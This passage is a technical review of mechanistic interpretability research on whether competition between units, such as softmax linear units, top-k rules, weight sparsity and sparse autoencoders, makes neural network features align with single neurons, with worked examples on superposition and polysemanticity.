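where $x_t$ is the input at time $t$ and $y_t$ is the list of the units' activities. Rotating all the outputs together leaves every product $y_t\cdot y_{t'}$ unchanged. The linear network, which Cengiz Pehlevan, Tao Hu and Dmitri Chklovskii derived, can therefore learn which subspace of the input to represent, but the objective does not determine the axes within it.

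Suppose the activities must be non-negative and the inputs form two groups, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. To match these similarities, the outputs for the two groups must have a dot product of zero. When no activity is negative, this is possible only if no unit is active for both groups. Without the restriction, the outputs (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) would match the similarities just as well. Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2015), in *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Network Derived from Online Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, showed that the non-negative network can cluster its inputs and discover sparse features.

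This is a cleaner comparison than the one between Földiák's two networks, where the thresholds and target firing rate also changed. Both versions have anti-Hebbian inhibition, but only non-negativity can fix the axes, and, as in the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, it does so only if the data are spread widely enough. Two inputs of length 1 with a similarity of 0.5, for example, are not. Their outputs must be 60° apart, but in a two-unit network they could lie at 0° and 60°, at 15° and 75°, or anywhere else between 0° and 90° that keeps this separation. At 15° and 75°, both units respond to both inputs.

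### Localised filters in supervised networks

Networks trained on labelled images also learn edge filters. The standard example is AlexNet, a 2012 photograph classifier, many of whose first-layer filters are localised and oriented. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, point out that such filters appear without an explicit sparsity penalty. But AlexNet did include competition, through a normalisation step in which strong activity in one channel reduced the activity of nearby channels at the same position. Its filters also covered only a small part of the image from the start.

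Fully connected networks are a better test because each unit receives the whole input and no connections link the units within a layer. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained small networks to distinguish two kinds of input that differed in how far their correlations extended. The units developed localised receptive fields when the inputs were non-Gaussian, but not on a Gaussian version of the task.

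A single ReLU unit is enough to produce this effect, so competition between units cannot be necessary for it. Lufkin and colleagues derived how such a unit's weights $w$ change early in training:

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w\cdot\Sigma_1 w}}\right) - (\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1)\,w.$$

Here $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the two kinds of input, $\tau$ sets the speed of learning, and $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately. The second term mainly controls the overall size of the weights, while the first controls their shape. The function $\varphi$ depends on how the individual inputs are distributed:

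| Entry | $\varphi$ for Gaussian inputs | $\varphi$ for inputs of 1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

For Gaussian inputs, $\varphi$ is a straight line. For inputs of 1 or −1, it boosts large entries disproportionately, so weights that are already strong grow at the expense of the others. Grossberg found a similar condition for a single winner among competing units, but here the competition is among the weights of one unit.

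Inputs that are always 1 or −1 promote localisation most strongly, yet they are far from sparse because they have the lowest possible kurtosis. Lufkin and colleagues predicted that localisation would fail for elliptical distributions, even those with high kurtosis, and their simulations confirmed it. An elliptical distribution becomes the same in every direction once its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so it has no preferred axes to recover.

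Pruning, which removes connections from a trained network, can have a related effect. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) examines fully connected networks that are repeatedly trained and then pruned of their smallest weights. The remaining weights form local receptive fields without an explicit penalty on activity or weights.

An edge detector needs orientation selectivity as well as a localised field. Lufkin and colleagues' theory explains why a unit's weights concentrate in one place, but not why the unit might be selective for orientation.

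### Specialised units in plain networks

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, measured selectivity directly in networks with no added competition. Each network was a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 4,096 units and no connections between the units in it. Training minimised the squared error of a single numerical output, with at most a very small penalty on the weights.

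The inputs had 60 coordinates and came from 25 equally common clusters. An input from cluster $c$ had a value close to 1 in coordinate $c$ and close to 0 in the rest of the first 25. The correct output depended only on coordinate $25 + c$, through a nonlinear function assigned to that cluster. The remaining ten coordinates were irrelevant. The network had to learn to identify each input's cluster and the relevant coordinate without being given cluster labels.

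Abedsoltan and colleagues called a unit specialised if the projection of its weight vector onto the two coordinates of one cluster had at least 90% of the vector's full length. For each specialised unit, they calculated the share of its activation energy (its average squared activation) that came from its own cluster. They counted only active units, defined as the smallest set that accounted for 99.9% of the layer's importance, which they measured by the sizes of the weights.

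| Activation function | Active units | Specialised (% of active) | Over half of energy from own cluster (% of specialised) | Both (approx. % of active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 65.7 | 10 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 45.7 | 36 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 95.6 | 42 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 71.8 | 41 |

GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU. In ReGLU and SwiGLU, each unit passes one weighted sum of the input through an activation function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the directions of the weights, essentially no units counted as specialised. A unit that responded equally to all clusters would get 4% of its energy from each.

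The percentages depend heavily on how many units count as active. ReLU had the lowest share of units that met both criteria but the largest number, about 400 compared with 170 for ReGLU. Specialised weights also do not guarantee a selective response. With GELU, over three quarters of the active units had weights that belonged to one cluster, but fewer than half of these got most of their energy from that cluster.

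In the first experiment, the relevant directions lay along the input coordinates, which might have caused the units to specialise. A second experiment therefore used 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, with directions that did not follow the coordinates and were not all at right angles. The share of active ReLU units that specialised rose to 22.2%, and 99.5% of those got most of their energy from one cluster. For ReGLU, the figures were 75.3% and 99.2%.

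These selectivity rates are much higher than we would expect if the axes were arbitrary. But the task favours selective units, because only one cluster is present at a time and each has its own rule. The first experiment also had about 24 specialised ReLU units per cluster, so no single unit stood for a cluster. Most active ReLU units did not specialise.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that units can specialise while learning almost independently. Their theorem covers ReLU units with very small random initial weights, trained on a simplified task in which every cluster uses the same cubic function. Early in training the network's output is close to zero, so each unit learns from nearly the whole target, regardless of the other units. Each unit's weights then move towards one cluster's plane. Directions that combine several clusters are unstable, and the unit's random starting direction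 determines which cluster's plane it approaches.

Nothing pushes the units towards different clusters, but with enough units, chance alone is likely to cover every cluster. With $K$ clusters and $m$ units, the probability that every cluster gets at least one unit is greater than $1 - Ke^{-m/K}$. For 25 clusters, 156 units make this at least 95%. The theorem concerns only the direction of the weights in early training, and does not establish that the units respond selectively. Still, it counters one argument for competition, that without it all the units would learn the same thing. Units that follow Oja's rule all learn the same thing because only one direction is stable, but here there are many stable directions, and random starting weights spread the units among them.

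### Implicit competition

Someone who credits competition could reply that these networks have a less visible form of it. Units trained on a shared error affect one another, because once some account for part of the target, the others have less left to learn. A limit on total activity or on the number of units could also count as competition. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, describe features in large networks as competing for a limited number of neurons.

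The reply is right about the shared reconstruction error, which is the source of the inhibition between overlapping basis functions in Olshausen and Field's model. This error can also help explain why units in a trained network differ from one another. But the units of a linear network share an error too, yet the network can mix its features freely. And in Abedsoltan and colleagues' theorem, units still specialise in the limit where their influence on one another vanishes.

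An energy budget is a weaker case. Whittington and colleagues fix the total variance of the units, so one unit can vary more only if another varies less. Rotating the code leaves that total unchanged, so the fixed total doesn't favor an aligned code. The preference for alignment comes from the extra baseline that a unit needs when it carries two features. We could reasonably say that the features compete for the unit, as weights do within the single unit that Lufkin and colleagues studied. But this differs from the competition in older models, where units suppressed one another, and it gives no reason to expect that adding lateral inhibition to a network would align its features.

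Competition for a limited number of units can even lead features to share them. Dravid and colleagues looked for neurons with closely matching activity in independently trained language or vision models. The number of these recurring neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A tenfold increase in neurons would yield about three to five times as many recurring neurons, so their share of the network would fall. The recurring neurons became more selective in larger models, while the others remained less selective. To explain this, Dravid and colleagues propose that the most important features get neurons largely to themselves and the rest share neurons in superposition. If so, the same scarcity produces both selective and polysemantic units, so scarcity alone cannot explain why a feature aligns with a unit.

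The case that competition aligns features with units is stronger where one unit's activity directly changes another's response and removing that effect would change what the units detect. Földiák's network for the bars problem and winner-take-all pools meet both conditions. Non-negative similarity matching also uses inhibition to compute its code. In these models, competition is part of the explanation, along with a nonlinearity and suitable data.

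If every shared error, budget or limit on size counts as competition, then almost any trained layer with more than one unit has it, including linear layers whose axes are arbitrary. The second premise could not then distinguish networks that align their features with units from networks that do not. Experiments could test the narrower claim that making units suppress one another aligns more features with single units when the data, the activation function and the penalty on each unit's own activity are held fixed.

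## Competition between units in modern networks

Elhage and colleagues came close to such an experiment when they trained language models with and without mutual suppression between neurons. In a standard transformer, tokens (words or pieces of words) already compete in the attention layers, which carry information between them. These layers use a function called softmax to turn scores into positive shares that sum to 1, so one token's share can rise only if another's falls. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling*, replaced this softmax with a rule that keeps a single winning token and compared the rule to lateral inhibition, though the competitors are still tokens. The neurons in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, do not compete in this way, because each applies an activation function such as GELU to its own input.

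### Softmax linear units

GELU is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, which multiplies a neuron's input $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on $x$. Elhage and colleagues replaced this factor with the neuron's softmax share, and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

A strong input to one neuron now reduces the outputs of all the others. The table follows two inputs through a layer of four neurons. Both have length 4, but one is concentrated in a single neuron and the other is shared between two:

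| Input | After SoLU | Length after SoLU | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (2.83, 2.83, 0, 0) | (1.34, 1.34, 0, 0) | 1.89 | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

The concentrated pattern keeps 95% of its length and the shared one only 47%, so SoLU should favour features that lie along one neuron's axis. But SoLU made the models perform like standard models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues found that adding layer normalisation after SoLU removed this penalty. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Apart from a learned rescaling, its output has the same length for every input, so the shared pattern regains the length it lost.

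Layer normalisation also cancels the softmax denominator, which is the same for every neuron:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x}),$$

where the exponential on the right acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues note that a model with this exponential activation would train identically. The suppression in the SoLU formula therefore has no effect on anything the model computes afterwards. What remains is a steep response curve for each neuron, together with the normalisation, in which a strong neuron still shrinks the others by raising the standard deviation.

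Elhage and colleagues tested whether the neurons had become easier to interpret by comparing 60 neurons from the SoLU model with 60 from its standard counterpart at each of five model sizes. The evaluators were members of the team, but did not know which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron looking at passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% of the standard ones.

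In the largest model, with 64 layers, the shares were 33% (20 neurons) and 42% (25 neurons), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra layer normalisation but a standard activation function scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, so the activation function explains only part of the improvement.

Some of the neurons seemed to have very specific meanings. One responded to numbers only when they counted people, and another to text in base64, an encoding common in web addresses. In several cases, a neuron in a small model appeared to split in a larger one. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal text was replaced by neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. Rumelhart and Zipser's letter detectors were similarly replaced by word detectors in a larger pool.

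The evaluators looked only at strong activations, and only before layer normalisation. One researcher therefore examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blinded.

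Elhage and colleagues suggest that these models have two tiers of features. Neuron-aligned features dominate the layer whenever they are present. When none is present, features spread over many neurons produce small activations, which layer normalisation amplifies for the next layer. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to find while hiding others. The team later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron that has one meaning when strongly active may have others when weakly active.

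### Superposition as an objection

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some features must share neurons. Competition that prevents sharing would then force the network to give up some features. This objection to the third premise fits the results with SoLU, where performance fell when the activation function suppressed shared patterns and recovered when layer normalisation let them through again. Elhage and colleagues regard this result as circumstantial evidence that superposition causes polysemanticity.

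In their later work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that whether neurons represent single features depends on how often features occur. In one network with ten features and five neurons, some neurons represented a single feature when features were common, but all of them became polysemantic as features became rarer. When each feature was present in no more than about 4% of inputs, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons.

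Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them. Suppose every feature activates both neurons in its own pair with strength 1. If $h_1$ to $h_5$ are the neurons' activations, a later layer can recover the feature assigned to neurons 1 and 2 by computing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4 - h_5,\; 0).$$

This gives 1 when that feature is present alone and 0 when any one of the other nine is present alone. Five neurons can therefore represent ten features without error, as long as only one is present at a time. Errors occur when features coincide. If the features are independent and each is present in 4% of inputs, then when a given feature is present, there is a 31% chance that at least one other is too. If each is present in 1% of inputs, that chance falls to 9%.

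The rarer features are, the less they interfere with each other when they share neurons. In Olshausen and Field's model, which had plenty of units and a sparseness penalty, rarity instead favored giving features separate units. A standard MLP layer has a limited number of neurons and no such penalty.

Superposition need not affect every feature equally. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself, from 0 to 1. The total capacity cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In the networks it analyses, many features get either a whole dimension or none, depending on how much they matter to the loss. With too few neurons, a network may therefore leave some features out instead of mixing them.

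Adding neurons doesn't make every neuron a detector for a single feature either. In the toy models in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), larger layers had more single-feature neurons, but the share of such neurons was highest when there was one neuron per feature.

### One active unit per input

A strict winner-take-all rule prevents superposition, because no feature can be spread over several neurons if only one is active at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained language models under this restriction and report in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that single neurons still responded to several unrelated features, even without superposition.

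They explain this by the loss that language models minimise. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss, measured in nats, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose there are four equally likely contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. The layer has two units, and exactly one of them is active for each context, always with the same strength. The model can then make only two different predictions.

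If one unit responds to A and B and the other to C and D, each prediction divides the probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. If one unit responds only to A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but has to divide the probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, and the loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 = 0.82$ nats.

| Contexts for unit 1 | Contexts for unit 2 | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
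|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A | B, C, D | 0.82 | 0.50 |

In this example the context determines both the next token and the active unit, so the lowest loss for a given grouping is

$$L = H(\text{token}) - H(\text{unit}),$$

where $H$ stands for entropy. The data fix the first term. The only way to reduce the loss is to increase the second, which is largest when the units are active equally often. It makes no difference which contexts share a unit, so pairing A with C or D would work just as well. If A were more common than the other three contexts, which remain equally likely, it would get its own unit only if it made up more than 40% of the inputs.

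The difference grows when contexts greatly outnumber units. With 1,000 equally likely contexts and 100 units, the loss is 2.30 nats if each unit is assigned ten contexts, and 6.13 nats if 99 contexts each get their own unit and the other 901 share the last one.

The example assumes that the contexts have nothing in common. If A and B had the same next token, pairing them would give the lowest loss, and their unit would detect something they share. A unit that responds to several contexts is therefore not always polysemantic. The example also assumes that units respond with a fixed strength, but this matters less, because a unit with graded activity could lower the loss by responding to each context with a different strength and would still respond to all of them.

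The result depends on the loss. Both groupings have the same squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, as the last column of the table shows. Bricken and colleagues say that training on squared error may even favour units with one feature, depending on how important the features are. They concluded that, because language models minimise cross-entropy, changes of architecture could not make them fully monosemantic, with one feature for every neuron. Their argument applies when there are too few units for every distinct context to have its own, which is a safe assumption for ordinary text.

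### When two features choose the same neuron

Polysemantic neurons can also appear in a layer with plenty of room. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity, because it results from chance at the start of training. Their post *Incidental polysemanticity* explains the mechanism with a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It has $n$ features and at least as many hidden neurons, $m$. Each input contains exactly one feature. The list $W_i$ holds the weights of feature $i$ on the hidden neurons, and the network uses the same weights to encode and decode the feature. Training minimises

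$$\sum_i\Big[\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\max(W_i\cdot W_j,\,0)^2 + \lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_1\Big].$$

The first term is the error in reproducing the feature that is present, and the second is the error from other features that wrongly appear in the output. The last term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the hidden neurons' absolute activations. This is an L1 penalty, one of the penalties Olshausen and Field tried.

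Early in training the second term has little influence. Apart from a constant factor, the other two change a positive weight $W_{ik}$ at the rate

$$\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)\,W_{ik} - \lambda.$$

Each weight grows in proportion to its size, but the penalty subtracts the same amount, $\lambda$, from every weight's growth rate. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three neurons, and $\lambda$ is 0.115. The rates are then +0.023, 0 and −0.023, so the largest weight grows and the smallest shrinks. As the weights become more concentrated, the size a weight needs to keep growing rises, until only one neuron represents the feature.

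This competition aligns every feature with a neuron, but neurons compete for each feature separately, so the same neuron can win more than one. A neuron that represents two features is not a single-unit detector of either, even though both lie along its axis.

With random starting weights, two given features have the same strongest neuron with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is $n(n-1)/(2m)$. What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights:

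- If the signs are the same, each feature produces a false output for the other. The resulting error soon drives one or both weights to zero.
- If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron's activation positive and the other makes it negative. A ReLU at the output removes the false response, so there is no error to separate the features.

About half of the collisions are of the second kind, which gives roughly $n^2/(4m)$ polysemantic neurons:

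| Features | Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 256 | 256 | 127.5 | 64 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 8.0 | 4 |

Experiments with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula. With $n$ features, keeping the expected number below one requires more than $n^2/4$ neurons, which is 2,500 for 100 features and 25 million for 10,000.

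One commenter on the post suspected that the result depends on features never occurring together. If two features that share a neuron were present at equal strength, their contributions would cancel and the network would lose both. Training would then favor separating them. The hidden neurons in this model can also take negative values, unlike ReLU neurons, and the post acknowledges that L1 penalties are uncommon in practice. It suggests other ways that features could share a neuron without harm, for instance if the context always makes clear which one is present.

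### Top-k and weight-sparse language models

More recently, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) tested competition between units directly in language models. In *TopK Language Models*, they applied a top-k rule to the hidden state, the list of activations each layer passes to the next. In all but the last two layers, they kept the 64 largest of 1,024 or 2,048 activations and set the rest to zero. They phased the rule in over the first fifth of training. Normally only linear operations surround the hidden state, so a top-k rule should affect its axes more than those of an MLP layer.

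Takahashi and colleagues measured each unit's token entropy, which is low when the unit's activation is concentrated on a few tokens. In models with 24 layers, the entropy was between 6 and 7 wherever the top-k rule applied. In the standard models, it was about 9.4 in the early layers and between 8 and 9 near the output. If the entropies use natural logarithms, a unit with an entropy of 6 to 7 is as selective as one that responds equally to between 400 and 1,100 tokens of the 32,000-token vocabulary, while an entropy of 9.4 corresponds to about 12,000 tokens.

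Some of this reduction follows from the rule itself. If 64 of 1,024 units are active at a time, the average unit has to be inactive 94% of the time. Token entropy also doesn't measure whether the tokens that activate a unit are related, so a unit that responded only to two unrelated words would have a very low score.

Takahashi and colleagues give stronger evidence for one unit, which responded to text about work. When they amplified its activation, the model produced text about work. They could follow the unit's development during training. Once it had formed, the same coordinate represented work in every layer.

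The top-k models performed worse overall. In the largest pair of models, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, where guessing would give about 25%. Takahashi and colleagues call the models' results competitive, which is true of some of the other benchmarks but not of ARC-Easy. As with SoLU before the extra normalisation, competition made units more selective but worsened performance.

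In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mainly restricted the connections between units. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also mildly limited activity, allowing about one activation in four to be non-zero.

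Sparse weights favour particular axes even if units do not suppress one another. A neuron that reads from only one of two channels in the hidden state has weights such as (1, 0). If we rotate the channels by 45 degrees, the same neuron needs weights of (0.71, 0.71), so it has two connections instead of one. A limit on the number of connections therefore penalises the rotated code. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights also led to sparser activity in the hidden state.

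For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could perform the task when the activation of every other unit was replaced with its average. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in standard models with a similar training loss. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

In one task, the model had to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One unit was positive for both single and double quotation marks, and another was positive for double and negative for single. An attention head used the first unit to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The second unit responds to both types of mark, but it can still detect a single feature because its two signs represent two values of one property, like the positive and negative values of $a$ in the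 earlier edge example.

Gao and colleagues examined three circuits in detail, which they chose because they seemed simple. Only some of the units in the quotation-mark circuit kept a single meaning across the whole training distribution. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in standard models. The approach also requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a standard model of similar ability. A later study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, examines single weights across the full training distribution, because a component whose function seems clear on one task may do something else on other inputs.

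### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues turned from changing the architecture to analysing the activations of a network that had already been trained. A sparse autoencoder applies sparse coding to these activations. It takes the activations $x$ of one layer and computes a longer list of its own, $f$, from which it reconstructs $x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d.$$

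Each entry of $f$ is the activity of one added unit, usually called a latent, and the corresponding column of $W_d$ is the latent's direction in the original layer. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the biases $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on $f$. This is essentially Olshausen and Field's cost function, with a layer's activations in place of pixels and coefficients that cannot be negative.

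Other versions make latents compete explicitly. A top-k autoencoder keeps only the $k$ most active latents, and its loss needs no penalty on activity. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) credits this design to Makhzani and Frey (2014). In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) select the strongest activations across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. This method reconstructed activations from the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than the ordinary top-k rule did.

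The top-k rule is cruder than the inhibition in Olshausen and Field's model. In the earlier example of two patterns with an overlap of 0.8, inhibition silenced the second unit when the input matched the first pattern. A top-k rule with $k=2$ would keep both latents active if the encoder used the patterns as its weights. The autoencoder computes its latents in a single pass, so its encoder has to learn different weights to avoid this false response.

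Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer with one MLP layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents and focused on one with 4,096. They argue that the typical latent is interpretable and that latents are more monosemantic than the model's neurons. The autoencoder minimises squared error, so the argument about cross-entropy does not apply to it.

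A sparse autoencoder can find the same features whether they lie along the neurons' axes or are spread across all the neurons, so its success does not show that the original network's features are aligned with its neurons. If we rotate the layer's activations, we can rotate $W_e$, $W_d$ and $b_d$ to match. Every latent then has the same activity, and the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty are unchanged. The single-unit detectors are in the layer that the autoencoder adds, where the sparsity penalty or top-k rule acts.

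Features may still be more closely tied to neurons than the polysemantic examples suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that one can describe a language model's computations as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder latents. Sparsity alone does not show that each neuron represents only one feature, but this result, like the specialised neurons in plain MLPs, is hard to reconcile with the idea that the neuron axes are completely arbitrary.

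Latents can be polysemantic too. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes this to features that often occur together, even if they are not positively correlated. Combining such features in one latent can let the autoencoder reconstruct its input accurately with less activity, as in the earlier example of two edges that always form a corner. A dictionary of latents can therefore be accurate and sparse without having a separate latent for each feature.

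Autoencoders trained on the same activations also learn different dictionaries of features if they start from different random weights, as Takahashi and colleagues point out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both list this instability among the method's known failures. The directions themselves differ, not just the order of the latents, which would be harmless. One possible reason is that several dictionaries can describe the same activations about equally well, just as a Kohonen map of orientations remains equally good when every preference shifts by 5 degrees. A latent found in only one run is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the corresponding feature.

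Scores on standard evaluations do not settle whether sparsity ties features to single units. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Some latents never become active. Rumelhart and Zipser had the same problem with units that never won, which they addressed with leaky learning. Modern methods do something similar. Bricken and colleagues, for example, periodically reset inactive latents so that they respond to inputs the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) examines why the problem is much worse in some models than in others. With identical settings, almost no latents were inactive for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts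 protein structures.

They trace the difference to the average activation of the layer. If $\mu$ is this average and $w_i$ is the encoder weight vector of latent $i$, the latent's input at the start of training is

$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first part is the same for every input. If $\mu$ is large compared with the variation around it, latents whose weights point away from $\mu$ always have a negative input, so the ReLU sets their output to zero. Of the others, the latents best aligned with $\mu$ are among the top k for almost every input.

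Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance by $\gamma$, the length of $\mu$ divided by the overall size of the variation. When $\gamma$ is large, the share of latents that never win at the start of training is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $t_k$ depends on the fraction of latents allowed to be active, and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. With 64 winners out of 8,192 latents, $t_k$ is 2.42. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, the formula predicts that 98% of latents never win.

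Subtracting $\mu$ from the activations before training reduced the share of initially inactive latents from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost zero for ESM3, another protein model. Simon and colleagues could fit every language model they tested without inactive latents, so top-k competition does not inherently cause the problem. The centred autoencoder for ESM3 also learned more monosemantic latents, and recovered more biological concepts than an uncentred one with four times as many latents.
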